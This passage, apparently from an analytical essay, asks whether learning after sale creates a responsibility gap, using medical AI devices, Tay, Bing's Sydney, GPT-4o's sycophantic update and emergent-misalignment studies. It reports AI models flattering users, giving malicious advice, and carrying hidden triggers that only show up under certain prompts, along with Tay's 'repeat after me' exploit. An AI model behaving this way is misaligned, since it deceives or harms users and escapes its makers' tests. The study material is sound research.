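Most engineers do without such guarantees and rely on tests. If the finished model does about as well on new examples as on the training examples, they take this as evidence that it will do well in general. They mainly want to rule out overfitting. A rule overfits if it matches the training examples as well as some other rule does but performs worse on the whole range of cases. Marino and Tamburrini cite an experiment with decision trees, a simpler kind of learned model, in which overfitting reduced accuracy by 10 to 25% on most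 of five tasks. They add that a model can also overfit the test examples, so one that does well on both sets may still perform poorly later.

A test result therefore supports a forecast only if the test cases are representative of the later ones. In the 2003 trial, 307 of the 362 patients who had surgery (85%) had cancer, and only 5 of the system's 296 positive diagnoses in this group (less than 2%) were wrong. At the imaginary clinic above, where 10% of the patients have cancer, 82 of 177 positive diagnoses (46%) are wrong. The machine has the same error rates for people with and without cancer in both places, but a much larger share of the clinic's patients don't have cancer, so more of its positive diagnoses are false alarms.

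None of this reasoning requires the system to keep learning in use. Marino and Tamburrini write about "learning robots", but they describe an evaluation done when training is complete, and their doubts are about how well the results apply to new cases. A maker who has frozen her model has the same doubts about it.

They compare justifying the assumption of representativeness to the philosophical problem of induction, which asks what entitles anyone to draw conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. They suspect that it is equally hard. If they are right, the problem isn't special to machines. Engineers also draw conclusions about future bridges from past ones, and a general doubt about induction would excuse the builder of every bridge that has collapsed.

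A better version of their argument against the maker's ability to predict is that opacity makes it harder for her to know which differences between the test and the field are relevant. A bridge engineer has a theory of why bridges stand up, so she knows that a heavier truck matters and a truck of a different colour doesn't. The maker of an opaque network has no comparable theory of her product. If a hospital switches to a different stain for its slides, she may be unable to tell from the weights whether this matters, because she doesn't know which image features the network relies on. She can find out by testing the new stain, but only if she thinks to do so.

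### Three hundred tests without a failure

Suppose a maker tests a frozen detector on 300 independent cases and it makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a perfect run is $(1-p)^{300}$. She can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate for which this chance is below 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} < 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > 0.00994$$

So she can be fairly confident that the failure rate is at most about 1%. That is useful for a single clinic, but it could still mean up to about 10,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, she would need about three million tests without a failure.

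The calculation also assumes that she tested one model, once. Makers often train several versions and sell the one that does best. If she has $N$ versions that each fail 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of them passes $n$ tests by luck is at most

$$N(1-0.01)^n$$

With one version and 300 tests, this is about 5%. With twenty versions, the formula gives 98%, which is too high, but the real chance is still about 63% if the versions fail independently. She would need about 600 tests to have the same assurance as with one version. Testing many versions is one way to overfit the test data.

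A detector with a low failure rate can also fail every patient with a particular condition. Imagine a detector that misses every case of a rare tumour found in one sample in 500, but makes no other mistakes. Its failure rate is only 0.2%, and it has a 55% chance of getting through 300 test samples without an error ($0.998^{300} \approx 0.55$). Yet it will misdiagnose everyone who has this tumour. The maker could avoid this by collecting examples of the tumour and testing the detector on them separately, but only if she knows that the tumour exists.

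When the model is frozen, the 1% limit from the test applies to the thousandth patient as much as to the first, as long as new cases come from the same source as the test cases. For a detector that learns in use, the limit stops applying after the first update, because the maker tested only the version she shipped.

She doesn't have to start from nothing, however. An updated model can fail on a case only if the old model also failed on it or if the two models give different answers. If $d$ is the share of cases on which they differ, then

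$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + d$$

She can estimate $d$ by running both versions on a large pile of images and counting the disagreements. She doesn't need a pathologist for this, because the count doesn't depend on which version is right. If she makes the device reject any update that changes more than 0.5% of its answers, the limit on the failure rate rises only from 1% to about 1.5%. She should compare every update with the version she tested, not with the previous update, because ten small changes in a row could otherwise add up to 5%. But a device that is allowed to change only one answer in 200 cannot learn very much.

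Learning after sale therefore makes a real but limited difference to these tests. A maker can limit how far a model that keeps learning drifts from what she tested. But she can't stop the patients from changing, and if they do, the limit no longer holds, even for a model that stopped learning before sale.

### Locked and adaptive devices

In its 2019 discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan may get a different result next month.

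At that time, the AI devices on the US market were typically locked. To change one substantially, a manufacturer would probably have had to submit it for review again. The FDA recognised that this procedure did not suit devices that learn continuously, and proposed that manufacturers describe in advance what they expected to change and how. They would set performance objectives, follow a fixed protocol for making and checking changes, and monitor the device in real use. The agency offered the proposal for discussion and noted that it might need new legal powers to carry it out fully.

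By 2023 it had issued guidelines for a "predetermined change control plan" along these lines. Such a plan lets developers make a limited set of changes without a new submission if they specified those changes in the original one (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Regulating AI Adaptation*).

Such a plan doesn't fit well with Matthias's picture of a maker who gradually hands control to the environment. To write one, she has to specify beforehand which parts of the device may change and what results are acceptable. This limits what the device may do with what it learns, even though she can't predict what that will be. The FDA's discussion paper also separates learning from updating. A device can work out a change from new cases without applying it to patients, and it is updated only when the new version goes into use. This leaves time for a check in between, although the agency expected that some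 manufacturers might automate the whole process.

To find out how often AI devices change, Wu and colleagues reviewed 567 FDA authorizations up to July 2023, covering 416 devices. Manufacturers had reported at least one update for 101 of these devices. Most of the updates added functions or marketing claims. For example, one fracture detector initially covered wrists and later ankles and elbows too. Only six of the 416 devices (1.4%) had a reported update in which the manufacturer retrained the model on new data.

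The true number may be higher, because another 22 devices had model changes that their manufacturers did not describe precisely (such as "additional algorithmic enhancements"). If all of these involved retraining, the total would be 28, or just under 7%. To retrain a device, the manufacturer collects more data, trains a new version and submits it for authorization, and the hospital then replaces one locked model with another, so even a retrained device does not learn in use. In the whole sample, the typical interval between a device's authorization and its next update was 17 months.

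Wu and colleagues suggest that cost is one reason retraining is so rare. A manufacturer needs new data, experts to label it, and possibly another submission to the regulator. A new feature is also easier to sell than a slightly better version of an old one. Up to 2023, at least, this field showed little sign of the learning during use that Matthias had forecast.

### The same model at another hospital

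A locked device can still lose accuracy when the patients or the equipment change. Wu and colleagues mention Epic's widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers found that it performed much worse in a new hospital than initial reports had suggested.

Wu and colleagues measured this kind of loss under controlled conditions by training their own models to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. They did not test the four products that the FDA had already authorized for this task. Their X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Stanford Health Care in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. For each hospital, they trained five networks of the same design and averaged their predictions. They then tested each of the three resulting models on X-rays from the other two hospitals.

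They evaluated the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Trained at | Tested at Stanford | Tested in Boston | Tested at NIH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 0.851 | 0.830 | 0.823 |
| Boston | 0.799 | 0.879 | 0.782 |
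| NIH | 0.727 | 0.645 | 0.848 |

All three models did worse at other hospitals, but by very different amounts. The Stanford model lost less than 0.03 at either of the other hospitals. The NIH model fell from 0.848 at its own hospital to 0.645 in Boston, which is closer to guessing than to its original score. (Wu and colleagues give the largest loss as 0.18, but these two scores differ by 0.20.) The amount of training data doesn't fully explain the differences, since Boston had the most X-rays and its model still lost more than Stanford's.

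Next, the team retrained each model on 5,000 X-rays from a new hospital. Every model's score at the new hospital rose, by 0.075 on average. The NIH model improved the most and reached 0.883 in Boston, slightly above the score of the model originally trained there. But the retrained models' scores at their original hospitals fell by an average of 0.176. The Boston model's score in Boston fell from 0.878 to 0.610 after retraining on NIH X-rays.

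These results complicate the case for freezing. A device that adapted to each hospital could have avoided the worst result in the table. But a manufacturer that retrained one model on its newest customer's data and sent it to every hospital could have harmed the patients of its oldest customer. The manufacturer could keep a separate version for each hospital, but it would then have to test each one, as with elevators that have learned in different buildings. The losses at the original hospital may also be larger than necessary, because the team used a standard retraining method without adjusting its settings. Mixing in some of the old X-rays would probably have reduced them.

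A maker could certainly have foreseen this kind of loss. Wu and colleagues describe AI models as well known for losing accuracy when medical practice, patient demographics or the prevalence of a disease changes. A manufacturer that sells a detector to a new hospital today cannot plausibly say that it had no idea this could happen. But it couldn't have determined the size of the loss from the model's weights. Before testing, nobody had an obvious reason to expect that the Stanford model would largely keep its accuracy at other hospitals and the NIH model would not.

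A test at the new hospital would reveal the difference, which weakens the maker's excuse a good deal. If the NIH model were a product and its maker sold it to the Boston hospital without testing it there, a patient whose collapsed lung it missed could fairly complain that the maker should have checked. Freezing the model makes the test more useful, because the model that passes in March is still the same in September. The hospital would need to repeat the test only when something else changes, such as its scanner or its patients, and perhaps occasionally to catch changes no one noticed.

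Local tests are harder in the places that Matthias had in mind. To show by the method above that the detector misses no more than 1% of cancers, a clinic needs 300 confirmed cancers, all of which the detector recognised. If one patient in ten has cancer, the clinic must examine 3,000 patients and have an expert establish whether each one has cancer. A clinic that examines a hundred patients a month would need two and a half years. It could settle for a rougher test or borrow samples from similar clinics. It would then know less about the detector, and if nobody could reasonably have done more, the maker would have a better excuse.

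A maker could also run every sensible test and still miss something. She can list scanners, stains, age groups and types of tumour and check each one, since the input is always an image of the same sort of thing. But the network might also depend on a feature nobody thought to list, such as the ink one laboratory uses to mark its slides. If a new laboratory uses a different ink and the detector misses cancers there, the maker may have a good excuse even though the weights never changed. She can use that excuse only once, because after the first report she knows what kind of failure to look for and has to warn the other hospitals, which all have the same model.

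## Two Microsoft chatbots, Tay and Bing

Unlike the maker of a cancer detector, the maker of a public chatbot can't list beforehand the kinds of input it will receive. Microsoft released two chatbots that embarrassed it almost at once, Tay in March 2016 and Bing's chatbot in February 2023. It presented Tay as a program that learned from its users, whereas Bing's chatbot ran on a language model that OpenAI had already trained. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day and soon changed the early version of Bing's chatbot. The two seem useful for comparing a machine that learns after sale with one that doesn't, since they came from the same company and both had open-ended inputs.

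The comparison is less clean than it looks, mainly because it is doubtful how much Tay learned.

### What Tay learned

Microsoft gave Tay the personality of a 19-year-old American girl and released it on Twitter and two messaging apps. The company promised on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (Spokane Public Radio, 2016). According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019), Tay sent over 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, some of them racist, sexist or antisemitic. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Microsoft took Tay offline and blamed a "coordinated effort by some users". It later apologised. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally released Tay again on March 30 while testing it.

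Tay had a feature that required no learning, although the usual story is that Twitter users taught it to be racist. If a user told it to "repeat after me", it posted whatever the user typed next. In a 2016 post on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space, Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, traced how people found this feature. On launch day, users of the message board 4chan provoked Tay more or less at random for almost six hours without corrupting it. Then somebody stumbled on the command, and instructions for using it were on 4chan within five minutes.

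Thomas at first thought that Tay stored these phrases and reused them in other conversations. He withdrew this claim the same day because he could not find an example. Tay seemed to repeat a phrase once, and people then spread screenshots. He suspected that a developer had written the command as a fixed rule and forgotten to remove it. Flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* argues that the rule came from an older chatbot library. Neither writer had access to Tay's code.

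Not all of Tay's offensive tweets were copied. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) attributes many of the nastiest to the command, but also gives examples that nobody had dictated. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) says that a reporter who had done little to provoke Tay got an obscene reply on the first day.

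These replies could have come from what users had taught Tay that day or from its training before launch, which used public data and material by professional comedians. Thomas thought the Gervais reply looked like an ordinary mistake by a program that joins up words from a large collection of text. The Verge also found that, within 15 hours, Tay called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and tweeted "i love feminism now", which doesn't look like a steady move towards one view. However, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes Tay as having trained on users' messages and then repeated their offensive language unprompted to innocent people.

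To settle this, someone would have to have asked Tay the same questions on Wednesday morning and again on Wednesday night. Only Microsoft could have done that, and it published neither the code nor the training data. It also isn't clear what kind of learning Microsoft had in mind. One of Tay's developers, quoted in Walker (2016), said that Tay would get smarter in "how she can speak to you", which sounds more like adjusting to each user than like absorbing opinions from all of them. So nobody outside the company can say what share of the offensive tweets came from learning. Many came from the command, and learning from users is one of at least two possible explanations for the others.

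Thomas's post also quotes a better example of harmful learning after release, though it comes from an anonymous developer's comment. The developer said his chatbot became "casually racist" a day or two after he switched it on, and he used the logs to trace this to one especially hateful user. He left it running, and a few months later it was much less racist but still had lapses.

Microsoft had expected some abuse. Tay had prepared answers on a few sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner, a Black man put in a chokehold by a police officer, and it had a rule for the online harassment campaign Gamergate. In its apology, the company mentioned "a lot of filtering" and admitted to a "critical oversight for this specific attack". Microsoft didn't describe its quality checks, as Thomas points out, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone tried the command before launch.

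Tay is not a strong case of a responsibility gap. If a leftover rule caused most of the trouble, it was the kind of mistake that the traditional programmer Matthias describes makes and can correct. If learning from strangers on Twitter caused it, Microsoft could not have predicted which slurs Tay would post, but it could easily have predicted that some people would teach it slurs. MIT Technology Review wrote that Tay's behaviour "should surprise nobody at Microsoft".

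### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft did much more testing the second time, and Tay was part of the reason. Mollman's *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (2023) reports that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called Tay a catalyzing event for the company. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes how the company and OpenAI began in late summer 2022 to provoke harmful responses from GPT-4, the model behind the chatbot, with no extra safeguards in place. A team of experts then attacked the finished product in "numerous rounds" before the public preview, and other testers looked for weaknesses without trying to break it. By April 2023 Microsoft was also using a second chatbot to play a user in simulated conversations, and GPT-4 to check the results for harmful content. *The new Bing* doesn't say how much of this system existed at launch.

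A week after the launch, the columnist Kevin Roose chatted with Bing for two hours, as he describes in The New York Times' *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023). He started with ordinary questions and then asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide. The chatbot wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be alive. After about an hour it wrote that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. Later it wrote that he was not happily married. When Roose changed the subject by asking for help buying a rake, it gave him sensible advice with links, but then it started writing about love again.

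Roose had trouble sleeping that night, a small harm, but Microsoft plainly hadn't intended any of this. Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge*, its post about the first week, that chats of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or provoke it into an unintended tone. The company had not "fully envision[ed]" that people would use a search engine's chatbot for social entertainment. Scott told Roose that he didn't know why the chatbot had declared its love. He said that the vast majority of conversations in testing had been shorter and more focused, and that things like this "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

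This is hard to believe, because nothing prevents a company from paying people to chat with its product for two hours about their feelings, and a journalist found the problem in one evening. Microsoft may also have had a warning. It had tested earlier versions of Sydney in India since late 2020, and in November 2022 a user there complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude and written "you are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they resemble its later ones. According to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, someone on the Microsoft side tweeted that Sydney had run for a year "with no one complaining", and later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

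If the complaint was real, Microsoft could have known about this kind of failure more than two months before launch. In its defence, the Indian tests used earlier models, and a fault in one model need not recur in the next. But a tester who had read the complaint would have had good reason to test the new model with a long argument.

### Whether Bing's weights stayed fixed

Microsoft's public statements from the time don't establish whether Bing's weights changed during the days in question. The company was releasing changes daily and larger ones weekly, and these could have affected the search results, the filters, the hidden instructions or the model itself. In MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023), a spokesperson mentions work on "more advanced models to incorporate the learnings and feedback". This suggests that lessons from users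 would go into later models, but it doesn't clearly rule out changes to the current one.

Microsoft's remedy is better evidence that Roose's messages did not change the weights. In a second post, also called *The new Bing & Edge*, it limited users to five turns per conversation and fifty per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns the user had to start a new conversation. If Roose's messages had changed the weights, the change would have lasted into the next conversation, and clearing the old one would have been useless. Microsoft evidently thought the trouble was in the text of the conversation. It could still have updated the weights for other reasons that week, but that wouldn't be needed to explain what happened to Roose.

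### How a frozen model drifts

On each turn, Microsoft's system sent the language model four things: the user's new message $x_t$, the recent conversation $h_t$, the top search results $s_t$, and hidden instructions $m$ about how to behave. Leaving out any randomness, the reply was

$$y_t = f(w, m, s_t, h_t, x_t)$$

The weights $w$ can stay fixed while the conversation history $h_t$ grows with every turn. This history includes the chatbot's own earlier replies as well as the user's messages.

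A language model continues a text in a way that fits what came before. If the text so far is one question about lawn mowers, a paragraph about lawn mowers fits. If it is an hour of confessions about secret desires, half of them in the chatbot's own earlier replies, another confession fits better. An analysis in the AI Incident Database compares this to improvised theatre, where actors accept whatever premise their partner offers and build on it. Microsoft gave a similar explanation: the model sometimes answered in the tone of the question, and very long chats could confuse it about which question it was answering. Since each odd reply becomes part of the next input, a slight change of tone can grow. (This is a simple case of in-context learning, a change of behaviour in response to the current input.)

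Short tests can miss this almost completely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a conversation going wrong on its $k$-th turn is $k^2/100{,}000$. It is negligible at first and reaches 2.5% on turn 50. The chance that a conversation of $T$ turns goes wrong somewhere is

$$1-\prod_{k=1}^{T}\left(1-\frac{k^2}{100{,}000}\right)$$

For five turns this is about 0.06%, and for fifty turns about 35%. A tester who holds 300 five-turn conversations has an 85% chance of seeing no failures, even though about a third of fifty-turn conversations will fail. The cancer detector's 300 perfect tests had the same weakness.

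Testing a representative sample of conversations would not have helped much either. Microsoft found that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages, so a sample of 300 chats would include about three that long.

The number of possible conversations also grows exponentially with their length. If a user has only ten choices at each turn, there are 100,000 ways to spend five turns and $10^{50}$ ways to spend fifty. This is the same $n^t$ that made the learning machine untestable, even though the chatbot's weights are fixed. The chatbot still differs in two ways. Its conversation history disappears when the user starts a new conversation, while an elevator keeps what it has learned until somebody resets it. The chatbot's maker also decides how large $t$, the number of turns, can get.

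This explains why Microsoft limited conversation length first. It could do so within days, without retraining the chatbot or knowing why it had declared its love. The limit resembles the five-minute rule for the elevator. It was crude, because it also cut off harmless long chats. Microsoft soon raised it to six turns and said it intended to go higher.

In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan uses Sydney to introduce a more pessimistic argument. A language model can face endlessly many situations, so any set of tests covers only a tiny part of them, and the results fit a model that will turn on us at a set date as well as one that will behave well forever. He concludes that no test can reliably show how a model will behave. He is right that tests can't give certainty, but his argument, like the problem of induction,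 would excuse the maker of any product. Microsoft could have found out that long chats went badly by trying some, without being certain how the model would behave in every situation.

### An update that flattered people

In April 2025 a third chatbot surprised its maker in a way that fits neither pattern. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates. The update rolled out to users on Thursday, April 24, and Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's hidden instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

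Users had contributed to the change. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this addition and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings count for a fifth of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for two fifths, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The change happens at one third, and the maker may not notice when she crosses it. (The real system combines more signals, and OpenAI has not published their weights.)

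OpenAI tested the result before release, and its automated evaluations generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The small group seemed to like it. But such tests partly measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that has learned to please raters will do well on them, so the test was a poor check for this fault.

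None of the tests required for release measured flattery, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had told the model to avoid it in its published guidelines. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", mostly in tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway, and later described this as "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to give the numbers more weight than those testers' judgment.

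The elevator and GPT-4o both changed because of how people used them, but only the elevator changed itself. At OpenAI, people chose which ratings to use, ran the training, read the test results and decided to release the model. The FDA's distinction between learning and updating applies here, because there was time between the two for someone to say no. OpenAI had foreseen this kind of fault, had a hint that something was wrong with this version, and could have waited. It is difficult to find a responsibility gap here, and OpenAI itself wrote that interpreting user feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility".

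Updates from the maker also spread faults differently. The same fault reached ChatGPT users everywhere within two days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using the service each week at the time. But OpenAI could remove the fault everywhere by restoring one old version.

### Comparing the surprises

Bing's chatbot surprised Microsoft, although there is no sign that its weights were updated in real time from users' conversations. The flattering version of GPT-4o also surprised OpenAI, which had finished training it before release. A system can therefore surprise its maker without learning after sale. Tay is weaker evidence of learning in use than its reputation suggests, because a fixed command explains so much of what it posted.

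These cases don't show that frozen chatbots are as surprising as ones that learn. All three are famous failures, and chatbots that behave as expected rarely make the news. New America mentions one, Microsoft's XiaoIce, which ran successfully in China. The three systems also differ in many ways besides when they learned. Tay was a weaker program, released seven years before Bing, and it posted in public to people who wanted to break it. Bing's early users had signed up for a preview and chatted in private. The time each company took to act (16 hours for Tay, less than two weeks for Bing, about three days for GPT-4o) depends on publicity and on how worried the company was, as well as on how badly the chatbot behaved.

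A fair comparison would randomly assign users to two copies of one chatbot, only one of which would update its weights from its conversations. The testers would list every kind of failure they expected beforehand, then count the failures that weren't on the list.

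## A language model that generalized in unexpected ways

Outsiders couldn't see how Microsoft had trained its chatbots or what it changed from day to day. Experiments on emergent misalignment don't have this problem, because the researchers train a model themselves and question it only after training ends. A language model is "aligned" if it behaves as its makers want, which for a commercial chatbot means being helpful, honest and harmless. Emergent misalignment occurs when a little extra training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The model's weights stay fixed during the questioning, so learning after training can't explain any behaviour that surprises the researchers.

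### Insecure code and dinner parties

Jan Betley and his colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit, found the effect by accident in late 2024 while studying whether language models can describe their own habits. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned several large models, including GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished models further on a small, specialised dataset. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request, such as "Write a function that copies a file", with code that contained a security hole, and none of the examples mentioned the holes.

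The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected. When the researchers asked it to rate the security of its code out of 100, it answered 15. It also rated its own alignment at 40, which prompted Betley to try questions unrelated to programming. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the model wrote that "AIs are inherently superior to humans". It advised someone who was fed up with her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

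The model didn't do this every time. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025) that the same model might invite leading Nazis to a dinner party in one answer and Gandhi and Martin Luther King in the next. Answers to the same question can vary because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random. About 20% of answers were clearly bad on eight questions the team focused on, compared with about 6% on a larger set. The 6% figure is probably fairer, because the team chose the eight questions partly for showing the effect. The original GPT-4o gave almost no clearly bad answers out of thousands.

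As a control, the team trained a model on nearly the same requests with secure code. It gave bad answers at most 1 or 2% of the time, so training on code wasn't enough to cause the effect. In another control, the user asked for insecure code, for example to use in a computer security class, and most of the misalignment went away. The code still had security holes, but supplying it no longer deceived the user.

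The researchers also compared the insecure-code model with a "jailbroken" one, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The jailbroken model rarely gave malicious answers to innocent questions. The insecure-code model gave such answers more often, but it still refused most harmful requests, including one for a napalm recipe.

The same training had different effects on other models. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fewer bad answers than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the question asked for code. The rate was much higher for the newer GPT-4.1, perhaps 60% on the eight questions, though Evans was quoting that figure from memory.

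The team trained one version of the model to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular trigger, and secure code otherwise. When the trigger was present, this version also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, slightly more often than the ordinary insecure-code model did. It otherwise behaved normally, so someone testing it without knowing the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

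Before publishing, the team described the experiment to AI researchers who didn't know the outcome and asked them to predict it. The researchers did not expect anything like the actual result. In a mid-2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans calls this a "little survey" and says he knows of no theory that had predicted the effect either. Two follow-up papers, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, cite experts' failure to predict the result as a sign of how poorly people understand these models.

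Once the result was public, some people on Twitter found it obvious. The blog post *on emergent misalignment* quotes one who thought that a model deliberately trained to undermine its users would naturally get worse in other ways. Evans answered by pointing to the survey. Anyone who judges a maker after an accident has the same advantage of hindsight as these critics. A small survey can't prove that nobody could have predicted the effect, but it is better evidence than anyone's memory of what they would have said.

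### What a tester would have found

Suppose a company had fine-tuned GPT-4o on this data in 2024, without knowing that the code was insecure, and had sold the result. It could fairly say that no expert would have warned it, but it could have found the problem itself by reading a sample of the model's answers. If 6% of answers to open-ended questions are bad, fifty independent answers have a 95% chance of including at least one bad answer ($1-0.94^{50} \approx 0.95$), and an employee could read all fifty in a morning.

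However, she would have needed to ask the right sort of question. If she had checked only whether the model refused to explain how to make napalm, she would have been reassured. Still, asking a chatbot a few ordinary questions before selling it is a modest requirement.

The version with a trigger is much harder to catch, and something like it can arise by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three proposed remedies: mixing the bad data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and adding a prompt during training that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable. All three worked on the standard questions. Even when insecure code made up as much as 90% of the training mix, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were bad. But when the instructions told the model to format its answer as Python code, 22% of answers were bad after training on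 a mix with only 20% insecure code.

In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave malicious answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

Random testing is nearly useless against this. If the model gets 4% of questions about the sea wrong, and one question in 1,000 mentions the sea, then 300 randomly chosen questions have about a 1% chance of exposing the problem. A maker who knew about the poisonous recipes would think to ask about fish or, better, would delete the recipes. All the triggers that Dubiński and colleagues found resembled either the bad data or the prompt used to excuse it. So the maker's main difficulty is bad data that she doesn't know about.

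### Explanations inside the network

Evans guesses that training on the 6,000 examples changes the character the model plays. A language model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of people, and later training makes it play a helpful assistant. If the assistant becomes malicious, both insecure code and bad advice about husbands become more likely. An assistant who is malicious only when writing Python and well-meaning otherwise would fit the examples equally well, but hardly anyone like that appears in the original training text.

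In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, some of which people can interpret. They measured how active each of 2.1 million features was before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. Then they strengthened each one in the original model to see whether this produced bad answers.

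The researchers named the feature with the strongest effect "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their bad answers. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature and then saw the behaviour change.

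*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that fine-tuning on insecure code wears away the model's earlier alignment. On this view the model doesn't acquire a new character so much as lose an old one. But Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became misaligned to a similar degree. Erosion of safety training can't explain that very well, since this version had little of it to lose. (It had still learned to be helpful, so the erosion theory isn't completely refuted.)

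*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* examines why the training doesn't produce a model that is bad only in the narrow domain. The researchers were able to produce such a model by adding an extra penalty during training. But the broadly bad solution fits the training data more efficiently and is more stable when they disturb the model slightly, so ordinary training tends to find it.

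The paper also reports that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets end up with the same internal "direction" for misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). In one of their models, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made that model worse. They also reject the idea that the model adopts a complete evil persona, because a fine-tuned model behaves worst on questions that resemble its training data, while a model told to act evil does so about equally on all kinds of questions.

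These findings may conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues also found that the insecure-code model differed most from the others in its active features and in the kinds of bad answers it gave. Perhaps different changes inside a network can produce answers that people would call evil. How the behaviour spreads is unclear, according to Nature Asia's notice for the version that Betley's team published in *Nature* in 2026, and Evans told 80,000 Hours that nobody has a full explanation.

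### Predicting and preventing it

A maker may be able to foresee the effect without fully explaining it. Before the fine-tuning begins, Li and colleagues can predict which questions it will affect most. They run the original model on the fine-tuning data and average its activations. Then they run it on a new question and measure how far its activations are from that average. They predict that the model will give worse answers to questions whose activations are closer to the average.

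They tried this on 822 questions with twelve combinations of model and dataset. Distance and how evil the answers were had an average correlation of −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance ranked the questions perfectly. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero (−0.07). Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

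This is impressive for a result that surprised the experts less than two years earlier, but the −0.73 makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The researchers report the correlation for the best network layer, although many other layers worked too. They averaged the scores of up to twenty neighbouring questions, which smooths out differences between individual ones. They had also removed questions that don't lend themselves to evil answers. And the method only ranks questions, so the maker can't tell from it whether the worst of them will go wrong 2% of the time or 60%.

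Looking inside the model can also give a warning that ordinary tests miss. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model's misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only in mixes with much more bad data. So the model isn't completely opaque, at least to a maker who knows what to look for. These researchers already knew which behaviour they were looking for and had questions that brought it out. They write that finding unknown kinds of misbehaviour may be harder.

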